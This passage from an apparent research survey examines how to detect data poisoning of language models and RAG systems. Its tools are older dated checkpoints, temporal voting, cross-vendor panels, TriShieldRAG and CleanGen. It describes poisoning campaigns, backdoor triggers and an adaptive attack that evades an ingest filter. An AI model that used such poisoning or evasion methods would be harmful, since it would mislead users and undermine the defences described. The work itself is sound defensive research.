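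| Model | Gives the right year | Gives another year | Gives no answer | Support multiplies the odds by | Contradiction divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 80% | 10% | 10% | 40 | 8.8 |
| Poorly informed | 30% | 20% | 50% | 15 | 2.4 |

Support from the poorly informed model is still strong evidence, because a model that the attacker never reached would rarely give 1971 by chance. Contradiction is much weaker evidence, because the model often gives a wrong year anyway. A defender with a small old model should therefore be slower to reject a claim when the model contradicts it than to accept one when the model supports it. If the attacker may have reached the reference, the defender should instead be slower to accept a claim than to reject one.

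Claim B, the invented inspection failure of 2026, has no usable window because the event and the campaign date from the same year. If an older model has no record of the failure, that doesn't change the odds that it happened. The model can still be used to check older details in the story, such as who owns the dam or which agency inspects it. A report that gets these details wrong is suspect, but a careful attacker will copy them from real pages.

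However, the old model may invent an answer instead of staying silent. Yan and colleagues' 2024 model did this when asked what Claude Code is, a programming tool that Anthropic released in February 2025. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports similar errors from ChronoGPT, another series of dated models. When asked for the next name in a list of US presidents, the versions with training data ending in 2010 to 2013 all gave Bill Gates as the winner of the 2020 election. The system should therefore ignore the model's answer and record silence whenever the event is later than the model's cutoff.

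### Voting across yearly models

The procedure depends on knowing when the attacker started. A vote among models from different years gives some protection if the defender gets this date wrong. The idea comes from *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), which measures attacks by time instead of by the number of poisoned documents. An attacker can soon break a defense that tolerates only a fixed number of poisoned documents by posting more, but can't go back and start earlier.

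Wang and Feizi give each training document a birth date, the time at which it became available for collection. They then define two measures, in whole periods such as years:

earliness = (end of data collection) − (birth date of the first poisoned document) + 1

duration = (birth date of the last poisoned document) − (birth date of the first) + 1

If data collection ends in 2024, a campaign that started in 2022 and stopped in 2023 has an earliness of 3 and a duration of 2. The definitions also cover an attacker who removes honest documents.

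The central assumption is that attackers cannot set a document's birth date directly. They can choose when to post, and they can delay an honest document's date by blocking it and uploading it again later, but they cannot give a document a date from before their attack began. This assumption is reasonable if the birth date is when a crawler first fetched the page, but not if it is the date printed on the page.

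Wang and Feizi's defense, temporal aggregation, trains one model per period on the text of the last n periods and lets the latest k models vote. If an attack has an earliness of at most τ, only the last τ models can have seen any of it. The winning answer is safe if, among the remaining models, it leads every rival by enough to survive all τ suspect models voting for that rival. In the worst case for ties, the condition is:

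votes for the winner among the first k − τ models ≥ votes for the rival among them + τ + 1

Nine yearly models, with training data ending in 2016 through 2024, all give 1962. If the attacker may have poisoned the last four years, the five models from 2016 to 2020 remain, and 5 ≥ 0 + 4 + 1 holds. If five years may be poisoned, only four models remain, and 4 ≥ 0 + 5 + 1 fails. An attacker would therefore need to have started in 2020 or earlier to change the result. The condition does not count the votes of the last four models, so 1962 would still win 5–4 if all four had switched to 1971.

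If the campaign really began in March 2025, the 2024 model alone would be enough. The vote among all nine models helps if the attacker put up the first pages in 2022 and no crawler stored them until 2025. The vote guarantees only that a late campaign did not decide the result, and all nine models could still have learned the same old misprint. Most of them would also be no help with a fact from 2022.

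A second theorem covers attacks of limited duration, however long ago they happened. A poisoned document affects every model whose training window includes it, so an attack lasting τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 models. If each of the nine models trains on one year's text, a one-year campaign in 2017 can corrupt only one vote. If each trains on three years' text, the same campaign can corrupt three votes, and the other six still outvote them.

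Models trained on all earlier text lose this guarantee. The 2017 model and every later one would learn from the poisoned pages, leaving only the 2016 model clean. The guarantee against late attacks survives, because a model whose training data ends in 2020 still cannot learn from text written in 2021. The loss matters in practice because developers usually build a dated series by continuing to train the previous year's model. Even training on separate yearly crawls may not restore the lost guarantee, since a false page that stays online can appear in every later crawl.

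Wang and Feizi tested their defense with headline classifiers, which are much simpler than language models that answer questions. The classifiers assigned each headline to one of 41 news categories, using a dataset of 191,939 HuffPost headlines from February 2012 to December 2017. When 24 classifiers voted, each trained on one month of text, the defense provably protected a sizable share of test headlines against attacks that had started up to 8–11 months earlier or had lasted up to 6–9 months. The task was hard even without an attack, as a single classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested the vote on open-ended questions, where a system must first decide which differently worded answers count as the same.

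### Dated models and their abilities

The ChronoGPT series has the longest run of training cutoff dates. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained the 1999 model on about three passes over 7 billion tokens of text published before 2000. They then continued training on 65 billion tokens from 2000 to 2024 and saved one version per year, for a total of 26 including the 1999 model. The instruction-tuned versions can hold a simple conversation. In a standard head-to-head comparison with Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, a similarly small chatbot, an automatic judge preferred the 1999 version's answers 12.59% of the time and the 2024 version's 16.79%.

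Yan and colleagues trained each of their twelve DatedGPT models from scratch. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained two larger models, PIT-1.5B and PIT-4B, with 1.5 billion and 4.2 billion parameters. They fed in the text in date order and saved a checkpoint at the end of each year of text.

The table compares the 2024 versions with Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model trained without a date restriction. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. ARC-Challenge has difficult school science questions. Guessing scores about 25% on both. The scores are from Kelly and colleagues, who took the DatedGPT figures from the original paper.

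| Model | First and last versions | Parameters | Training tokens | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | about 1.5 billion | about 70 billion | 43.9% | 29.5% |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | about 100 billion per version | 53.2% | 34.7% |
| PIT-1.5B | 2013–2024 | 1.5 billion | 170 billion | 64.3% | 30.4% |
| PIT-4B | 2013–2024 | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion | 72.2% | 35.1% |
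| Gemma 3 4B | no date restriction | 4 billion | not compared | 76.0% | 54.9% |

Kelly and colleagues' conclusion that restricting the dates of the training data reduces performance very little holds for HellaSwag but not for the science questions, where PIT-4B trails Gemma by 20 points. The science questions matter more here because a fact-checking reference needs knowledge more than fluent continuations. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the tuned 2024 versions of DatedGPT and PIT-4B scored 23.7% and 23.1% on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Small models without date restrictions did about as badly in the same comparison, so size is probably a bigger problem than the cutoff.

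The dated models do better on very well-known facts. In tests by He and colleagues, the yearly ChronoGPT versions were asked about six presidential elections and six major events, such as the Enron scandal and the 2003 SARS outbreak. On items within their training period, they answered 67 of 83 correctly about presidents and 76 of 80 about events. These results are encouraging for questions about presidents, but the completion year of one dam is far more obscure.

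For claim A, an ordinary model from 2024 is therefore the better choice. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o both appeared before March 2025, and both answered most of Zhou and colleagues' search questions correctly without documents. Point-in-time models are more useful when the suspected campaign began before capable open models existed, or when a defender wants to take a vote across answers from a series of yearly models.

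### The cost of training one

A common estimate is that training a language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. This gives about 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations for one DatedGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and about 2.5 × 10²² for PIT-4B, which has 4.2 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

Dividing the number of operations by the chip's speed gives the training time. An Nvidia A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second, and an H100 about 9.9 × 10¹⁴. If training runs at 40% of the maximum speed, one DatedGPT model should take about 1,700 hours on a single A100, and PIT-4B about 17,700 hours on a single H100.

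Yan and colleagues report about 2,000 GPU-hours for each round of pretraining. This figure must be for one model, since training all twelve in that time would require running the chips at four times their maximum speed. Kelly and colleagues report about 28,000 GPU-hours on H100s and the similar GH200s. This is well above the estimate and implies that their training ran at about 25% of the chips' maximum speed.

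At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the twelve DatedGPT models would cost about $48,000 and the PIT-4B run about $56,000. The PIT-4B figure covers all the yearly checkpoints, because a single run trained on the text in date order. These are modest sums for a company, but the resulting models are weak references. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 250 times as much computation as PIT-4B, or about $14 million at the same speed and price, so keeping a good existing model is much cheaper than training a new one.

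### Checking the cutoff date

A reach probability of zero is only as reliable as the dates on the training text. Yan and colleagues used crawl dates, which are safer because they can be later than the date a page was written but never earlier. Publication dates can be too early. He and colleagues warn that digitized print may carry a wrong date, which could let later text into an earlier model, and an attacker can do the same by backdating a web page. Kelly and colleagues describe the timestamps in their web dataset, FineWeb, as publication dates, while Yan and colleagues describe those in a subset of the same dataset as crawl dates. A defender should find out which kind of date a developer used.

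Instruction tuning can also bring in later knowledge, because developers often have a newer model write the example conversations. The three teams handled this in different ways:

- He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 screen the examples and kept only those that it was fully confident contained nothing from after 1999, which left more than 425,000.
- Kelly and colleagues had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 nano, remove facts that could become outdated. This is a different test, and their instructions class a statement about React 18, a piece of software from 2022, as timeless because it will not change. A model that supposedly ends in 2013 could learn about it.
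- Yan and colleagues let a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, use only words from a dated source page plus a fixed list of connecting words, and a script rejected anything else. This keeps out new names and numbers, although a writer could still rearrange the permitted words into a false statement.

This route is a small risk for a planted completion year, because the newer model would need to have learned 1971 itself and one of the examples would need to mention the dam. A defender can rule it out by questioning the raw model, before any tuning.

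A stated cutoff can also be a poor guide to what a model has learned. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text more easily, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Three models trained on a dataset with a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia had an effective cutoff of March 2020. But the RedPajama models had an effective cutoff in 2019, although their training data included a copy from March 2023.

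Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New releases of Common Crawl contain a lot of old text, and tools for removing duplicates miss copies that differ slightly, so many old versions of a page can outweigh one recent version. They also found that excluding a website can leave copies of its text in the data. The Falcon developers had excluded Wikipedia's address from their web data, but copies of its articles on other sites remained.

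A defender therefore needs two dates. The effective cutoff shows which facts the model is likely to know, while the date of its latest training text determines whether the attacker could have poisoned it. The RedPajama models behaved like models from 2019 on Wikipedia, but a campaign that began in 2021 could still have poisoned them.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates training cutoffs by asking models about dated events. xAI's Grok-4 answered well on events from early 2021 through late 2024, after which its scores dropped and its refusals rose sharply. The paper concludes that Grok-4's training data probably ends around then. This is plausible, but refusals do not prove that the training data contains no later text, because developers can train a model to refuse questions about events after a declared date.

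Where developers publish their training text, a defender can search it directly. Arunkumar and colleagues did this for the open model OLMo-2, using documents from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. They searched for exact 14-word passages and found matches for 68% of the documents released up to 2021 but none from 2023 onward. The latest matching document was from November 2022, a year before the model's documented cutoff. A failed search is some evidence that the model never saw a text, but not proof, because a paraphrase would not match. Statistical scores meant to detect whether a model has seen a text were far less useful. Among documents of the same type and year, one score barely distinguished those in the training data from the rest.

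Arunkumar and colleagues also found that a model can beat chance on events after its training cutoff, so it is easy to mistake a good score for knowledge of the outcomes. They gave models a calendar quarter and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing gives 0.5. A ChronoGPT version whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.64 across the full test and 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. It could not have known the later outcomes, so its general associations with dates must have happened to fit them.

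A score above 0.5 on later events therefore does not show that a checkpoint has seen later text. It is better to compare the checkpoint's score with that of a model that certainly has not seen later text, using the same questions. Modern models scored 0.66 to 0.83 on this test, and six of the seven clearly beat the ChronoGPT versions whose training data ended before each quarter.

In a simpler test by He and colleagues, none of the yearly versions named a president or event from after its cutoff. The test used only twelve prompts about famous facts, so it can't rule out that a stray later page about a dam got into the training data. But a serious failure of the date filter would probably have shown up in this test first, because so many pages mention those facts.

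### Telling a current model to ignore later knowledge

It would be much easier to tell a current model to answer as if its training had ended in 2024. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how well such instructions work. They took 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly, set a pretend cutoff at or before each event, and asked the model whether the event had ever happened. A model that followed the instruction would say no.

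The plain instruction worked 72.0% of the time. The best version, which had the model first restate its cutoff and then recall a relevant fact from before it, worked 89.5% of the time. Performance was worse on questions where the later event affected the answer only indirectly. GPT-4o answered 50.5% of these correctly with the plain instruction and 66.4% with the best one. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a study by Li and colleagues in which telling a model to ignore what it knew left a 52% gap between simulated and real ignorance.

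Better instructions would not solve the problem, because they cannot undo changes that the attacker's pages made to the model's weights during training. If those pages replaced 1962 with 1971, the false year would also look like old knowledge, because 1971 is decades before the pretend cutoff. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly could still include it.

For claim B, a model that obeyed perfectly would say nothing about 2026. That would keep the planted story out of the answer, but it would give no evidence about whether the dam failed its inspection, and a defender could get the same result by not asking the model.

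### Comparing answers before and after an update

Comparing an old checkpoint with a newer one can also show whether the model's answer has changed. Suppose the 2024 version of a model gives 1962 and the 2026 version gives 1971, the year on the retrieved pages. There is rarely a good reason to change a date that had been settled for decades, so the switch suggests the newer model may have learned from the attacker. The comparison should use finished models, since the answer a model prefers can flip abruptly during training.

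Models also change their answers without an attack. In He and colleagues' test, the ChronoGPT versions from 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama as the winner of the 2008 election, but every version from 2015 to 2024 named George W. Bush. The later training text can hardly have supported this error, and the small model had lost the correct answer.

The defender needs to know how often answers change in ordinary updates. Suppose a clean update changes 2% of a model's answers about settled facts. A check of 10,000 facts would then flag about 200, and a single planted change would be hard to spot among them. It is more efficient to start from a suspicious page and check only its claim. If one in twenty accidental changes would land on the year the page gives, the chance of an accidental match is 0.1% (2% × 1/20), so a switch to that year deserves attention. The switch can still be a legitimate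 correction or, for other kinds of claim, a true new fact, so the defender should look for better sources rather than automatically reject the claim.

Average scores are less sensitive to new training text than individual answers are. Arunkumar and colleagues compared consecutive dated checkpoints on economic outcomes that became public between their cutoffs, so only the later checkpoint could have learned them. The later one scored higher in two of five comparisons, but each comparison had only 16 to 20 questions, too few to show whether the new text had made a difference.

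### Keeping access to old models

All of this requires access to the old model, and commercial providers regularly shut down older models. A provider may also change which version a general model name refers to, so a defender who relies on a hosted model should request a specific dated version and record which one answered. Once the provider retires that version, the next oldest may have been trained on text from after the campaign began.

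Open weights are safer if the defender downloads them, because developers can remove models from hosting sites. He et al. could not compare their models further with another family of dated models because its developers had withdrawn it from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Kelly et al. could not find the DatedGPT weights when they wrote their paper, although Hugging Face now offers DatedGPT versions with training cutoffs as early as 2014.

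Storing models is cheap, since at two bytes per parameter an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140. A defender could save one capable open model each year, along with its release date and a cryptographic hash, a short code that would reveal any later change to the files. A model saved in late 2026 won't help against either dam campaign, but it may be the best available reference for checking a falsehood that someone plants in 2028.

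## Asking models from other developers

Old models contain no information about recent events, and many contain little about obscure subjects. A defender can instead ask current models from other developers, which takes one extra call per model and no archive of old weights. If the system uses an OpenAI model, for example, the defender might also ask models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral when the dam was completed, and count how many give the year on the retrieved page.

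Checking an answer with other developers' models may help because corrupting several companies' models may be harder than corrupting one. But any developer can collect a web page that an attacker publishes, so one campaign can reach all of them. Models can also agree on a false answer because they make the same ordinary mistakes. Researchers have measured these shared mistakes many times but have done very little to measure shared poisoning.

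### Why separate development does not guarantee separate failure

Software engineers ran into a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs all of them and uses the output that most of them agree on. Engineers who calculated the benefit assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on 5% of inputs would fail together on only 0.25%.

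Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is usually too optimistic. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. One program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two separately written programs both fail on a particular input with probability θ(x)², so their overall chance of failing together is

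P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The independent figure, (E[θ])², is correct only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failure more common.

The same reasoning applies to models and questions. Suppose that 10% of questions are difficult, that half of all models get any given difficult question wrong, and that every model gets the other questions right. One model is then wrong 5% of the time. Two models are both wrong 0.1 × 0.5² = 2.5% of the time, ten times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. If one model is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong is 50%.

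A majority vote doesn't help here. Among three models, the majority is wrong on half of the difficult questions, so the error rate stays at 5%. If the models' errors were independent, it would fall to about 0.7%. If 60% of models failed on each difficult question, the vote's error rate would be 6.5%, slightly worse than the 6% for one model.

Programs can fail on the same inputs even when their programmers don't copy from each other. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and their instructors told them not to discuss the work. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27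 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But cases where several programs failed were substantially more common than independence would predict, and some cases caused eight programs to fail. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

When two models are both wrong, they do less harm if their answers differ, because the defender can see the disagreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong option on questions they both get wrong.

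One study compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

In Kim and colleagues' regression, having the same developer raised the agreement rate only slightly, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 points on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than developer. The regression implies that two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both get wrong (calculated). A defender who picks the best model from each company is therefore picking models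 that tend to make the same mistakes.

On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

These rates probably overstate the problem for a question such as when the dam was completed. Multiple-choice tests offer only a few wrong options, written to be tempting, whereas an open question has dozens of plausible wrong years. Two unpoisoned models that haven't learned the date will rarely both answer 1971. However, an attacker who understands this can choose a falsehood that models already tend to produce, such as the year construction began.

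In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured how much models share forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. The average was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act as one forecaster with some noise.

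That conclusion seems too strong, because both errors are measured against the same outcome and will correlate even if the forecasts are independent. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters pick numbers at random around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the errors correlate at 0.25/0.29 = 0.86. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models learned from the same text. Spiro suggests overlapping training data as one possible cause, along with similar chatbot training and architecture, but doesn't test which is responsible.

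### The effective number of models

A defender can convert an error correlation into an effective number of models. Suppose n answers have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent answers, it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this formula to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They gave 529 problems to 15 open models and measured each error in powers of ten. Errors correlated at 0.591 between different models and at 0.906 between repeated answers from the same model. The table shows what these correlations imply, with a made-up value of 0.2 for comparison.

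| Number of answers | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.591 (different models) | ρ = 0.906 (same model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.7 | 1.10 |

Thirty answers from different models thus give about as much information as 1.65 independent answers, and no panel can give more than the equivalent of 1/ρ. Most of the available gain comes from the second and third models. Asking one model the same question thirty times adds little to its first answer.

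Adding weaker models can also cancel the benefit of variety. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average for teams that each used only one of those models.

Letting copies of a model see each other's answers made them agree more but barely improved their accuracy. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a team had fallen by 93%, but total error was only 2.1% below that of a single copy. Models that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's were about as accurate. A defender should therefore record each model's answer before it sees any others, because agreement after a discussion provides little extra evidence.

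The tested models had 3 to 72 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so the correlation may differ for the best current models. The formula also describes averages of numerical estimates. Votes on a fact, such as the year a dam was completed, are counted rather than averaged, so the formula is only a rough guide for them.

### Ordinary correlation and correlation under attack

All these studies measured mistakes that models make when nobody is attacking them, so their results are weak evidence about whether the same poisoning campaign has affected two models.

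Two versions of one developer's model, with training data ending in 2024 and 2026, probably make many of the same ordinary mistakes, but only the later one could have learned 1971 from a campaign that began in March 2025. The older version is therefore a better reference against this attack than a rival's new model, which could also have learned it.

Even when developers share a source such as Common Crawl, they filter it differently. The public filtering pipelines described earlier kept between 0.1% and 50.8% of the same poisoned text, so one company's filters might remove the false year from its training data even if another's do not. This difference in filtering is the main protection a second developer's model provides, but few commercial developers publish enough for a defender to know which companies' filters differ.

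A false year can also spread from one company's model to another's when developers train on other models' outputs. For a fact about a single dam, example conversations written by another model are a small risk, and the open web is probably a bigger one. If people repeat a chatbot's false answer in articles and forum posts, the next crawl will collect those pages too. They seem independent of the attacker's site, and every developer that uses them will have more training data that gives the year as 1971.

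To illustrate the effect on a panel with made-up numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that the attacker's pages get into the crawl that the developers share. If they do, each developer's model has a separate 60% chance of learning the false year. The chance that the attacker reaches any one model is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the models were independent, the chance of reaching two of them would be 0.18², or about 3%, but because they share a crawl, it is 0.3 × 0.6², or about 11%.

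Suppose, as before, that each model confirms a true claim 90% of the time and that an unpoisoned model gives the attacker's answer 5% of the time.

| Models that agree with the claim | Odds multiplied by, if exposure is independent | Odds multiplied by, with a shared crawl |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 17 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 68 | 10 |

A defender who multiplied the separate factors would be nearly seven times too confident after three agreements. The panel still helps, because each extra model adds a chance of finding one the attacker did not poison. If two models give 1971 and a third confidently gives 1962, the defender knows the date needs checking elsewhere.

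Asking more models helps much less with the invented inspection failure, because a model that has learned of it can only repeat the attacker's account. Models whose developers filtered out the pages will have no answer, but that is weak evidence that the failure was invented, since they probably wouldn't know about a real local inspection either.

### TriShieldRAG: three developers reading the same documents

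Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, tested a panel from three developers against planted documents. Its members were Anthropic's Claude, Mistral AI's Mistral Small and Meta's Llama 3.2, in a small version with 3 billion parameters. They hoped that a text that fooled one company's model would not necessarily fool the others. The panel is the last of three stages:

1. An ingest filter gives each document a suspicion score and blocks it at 0.5 or above. Repetitive wording raises the score, and an exact copy of the target question adds 0.5.
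2. A trust score ranks the remaining documents. Its weights are 45% for the source label, 35% for vocabulary shared with the other retrieved documents, and 20% for the retriever's own relevance score.
3. The three models answer from the same documents, and the system accepts an answer that at least two of them give. If all three differ, it drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and takes a second vote. A question can therefore need six model calls.

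Mohanty and colleagues used the released PoisonedRAG texts, five per question, and the same 2.7 million Natural Questions passages as the original attack. The full defense cut attack success from 79% to 1%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article, it cut the rate from 89% to 10%.

The ingest filter produced almost all of this improvement. On Natural Questions, it blocked planted texts for 99 of the 100 target questions, so the attack rarely reached the panel. The filter depended on a single clue, the copy of the target question at the start of each planted text. That copy gave the text a score of exactly 0.5, just enough for the filter to block it.

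Mohanty and colleagues then tested the defense against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defense and changes the attack to get around it. This attacker left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title, but kept the false text unchanged. All 500 documents passed the filter. On Natural Questions, attack success was 62% with the full defense and 56% with no defense. On HotpotQA, it was 85% with the full defense and 86% with no defense. The defense gave no measurable protection on either dataset, and attack success was higher with it only on Natural Questions.

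The test also favored the defense because the planted documents carried a label identifying them as poisoned, which reduced their trust scores. A real attacker would not supply such a label. Even so, because texts written to support the same false claim share many words, planted texts scored higher on average than accurate documents for shared vocabulary once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions (roughly one document in five), 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO.

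Mohanty and colleagues tested the panel itself by fixing how many of the five documents were planted, using planted texts that evade the filter.

| Planted texts among five | Attack success | Average agreement in the panel | Questions on which the retry dropped an accurate document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
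| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

Agreement was 0.96 with five planted texts, when the system gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time, and 0.94 with none, when it gave that answer 2% of the time. High agreement was therefore almost no help to the defender in judging whether the answer was true. Agreement fell as the first three planted texts were added and rose again only when no accurate document was left, so Mohanty and colleagues go too far in calling it "anti-correlated" with correctness.

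They blame the 6-point harm on the retry, which they say drops accurate documents because those have the lowest trust scores. The table doesn't fit this explanation well, because the retry dropped no accurate documents when three or more of the five documents were planted. The vote may be a better explanation. On several questions, Claude gave the correct answer or pointed out that the documents conflicted, but the two smaller models outvoted it. The undefended system used a single model, so switching to a panel could by itself have made the results worse.

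### Keeping the panel's answers separate

Mohanty and colleagues rightly conclude from their results that "isolation, not vendor diversity, is what buys independence." Panel members should therefore answer closed-book or from separate documents.

Closed-book answers are the simpler option. The defender can question each model the same way as an older one, but must also turn off web search, because a chatbot that looks up the dam may find the attacker's page, and the defender may not notice. TriShieldRAG's published algorithm gives each model the documents and a list of candidate answers, and a closed-book check should leave out both.

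The calls are cheap because the prompts are only a sentence or two long. The defender can save money by storing answers to common questions and asking the panel only about claims that matter. Privacy may concern some organizations more than price, since every question goes to several companies. Running open models locally avoids sharing the questions, but it requires hardware and the models are usually weaker.

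If the question is too recent or obscure for closed-book answers, the panel can work from separate documents instead. Mohanty and colleagues recommend the approach of RobustRAG, an earlier defense that gets an answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, so one planted passage can corrupt only one answer. Because the protection comes from separating the passages, a single model could do all the reading.

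This works only if enough of the passages contain the truth. Wang and colleagues found that about 70% of ordinary search results did not directly contain the right answer. At that rate, five results would include one or two passages with the right answer on average, and two planted passages could match or outnumber them.

### Comparing token probabilities: CleanGen

A defender with access to a model's internal probabilities can compare two models word by word instead of waiting for complete answers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, developed this method against backdoors, which make a model produce the attacker's content when a prompt contains a trigger. A possibly poisoned target model writes the response, and a reference model checks every token. The suspicion score of a token is

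s = P_target(token | text so far) / P_reference(token | text so far)

A backdoored model typically gives the attacker's words a much higher probability than a model without the same backdoor does. If a token's score is 20 or more, the system replaces the token with the reference model's choice. To save time, the target model generates four tokens before the reference model checks them together.

Li and colleagues tested CleanGen on five attacks and found that it reduced their success rates from 20–77% to 0–3%. Generation took 1.3 times as long on average, ranging from 1.19 to 1.5 times across the attacks. Scores on a general test of helpfulness hardly changed, and CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on prompts without a trigger. Thresholds from 5 to 50 gave similar results.

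The method assumes that the same attacker has not compromised both models. Li and colleagues allow the reference model to have a backdoor, and CleanGen still kept attack success to 5% or less when a different attack had compromised the reference model. They did not test pairs in which both models had the same backdoor.

Suppose a poisoned target model gives the false year 1971 a probability of 0.8 and a clean reference model gives it 0.02. The ratio is 40, so CleanGen would replace the year. If the reference model was also trained on the attacker's pages and gives 1971 a probability of 0.5, the ratio is only 1.6 and the false year stays.

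The tests also provide little evidence about using models from separate developers. The target models, Alpaca and Vicuna, are further-trained versions of Meta's Llama, and the reference models were Llama models too. The attacks were in the later training data, so a clean model from the same family was enough to reveal them. If Llama's original web data had contained the false completion year, the target and reference models could both have learned it. CleanGen also needs two models with the same tokenizer, the tool that splits text into tokens, and different developers often use different ones.

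CleanGen gives both models the same input, so in RAG both may give 1971 a high probability if that input includes the attacker's page. If the reference model is given only the question, the system may replace correct new facts from the retrieved documents, because the reference model also gives them a low probability. A high ratio is probably more useful as a reason to check a claim than as a trigger for replacing the word automatically.

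### Invented claims that several companies' chatbots repeated

The closest thing to a field test of shared poisoning is a false claim that spreads from one known source to several developers' products. In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, posted preprints about bixonimania, a condition she and her colleagues had invented. Within weeks, chatbots from several companies were describing it as real.

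That was probably too fast for training to be the cause, since developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. Live search is a more likely explanation, in which case the chatbots agreed because they had found the same preprints. This is the TriShieldRAG problem again, and we can't tell from the chatbots' answers how many of the underlying models would have repeated the claim closed-book. Later models may have learned the claim in training, but we can't find out by testing a chatbot with search turned on.

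Audits of how often chatbots repeat claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, have the same limitation. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. A later audit of four chatbots in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found such claims in only about 5% of answers. It attributed references to the network mainly to search tools finding few better sources on some topics. Both audits tested products that could search the web, so neither measured what the models had learned in training. A link to a Pravda site is good evidence that a chatbot found the page through search, but an answer without a link could come from search or training.

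A cleaner test would ask each developer's models the same questions with search turned off, using versions trained before and after the claim appeared. If only the later versions repeated the claim, training would be the likely cause, and the share of developers affected would give a rough estimate of how widely one campaign can spread. The questions should describe the symptoms and check whether the model names the condition, because a model asked "What is bixonimania?" might make up a definition from the word alone.

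## Checking against a curated reference corpus

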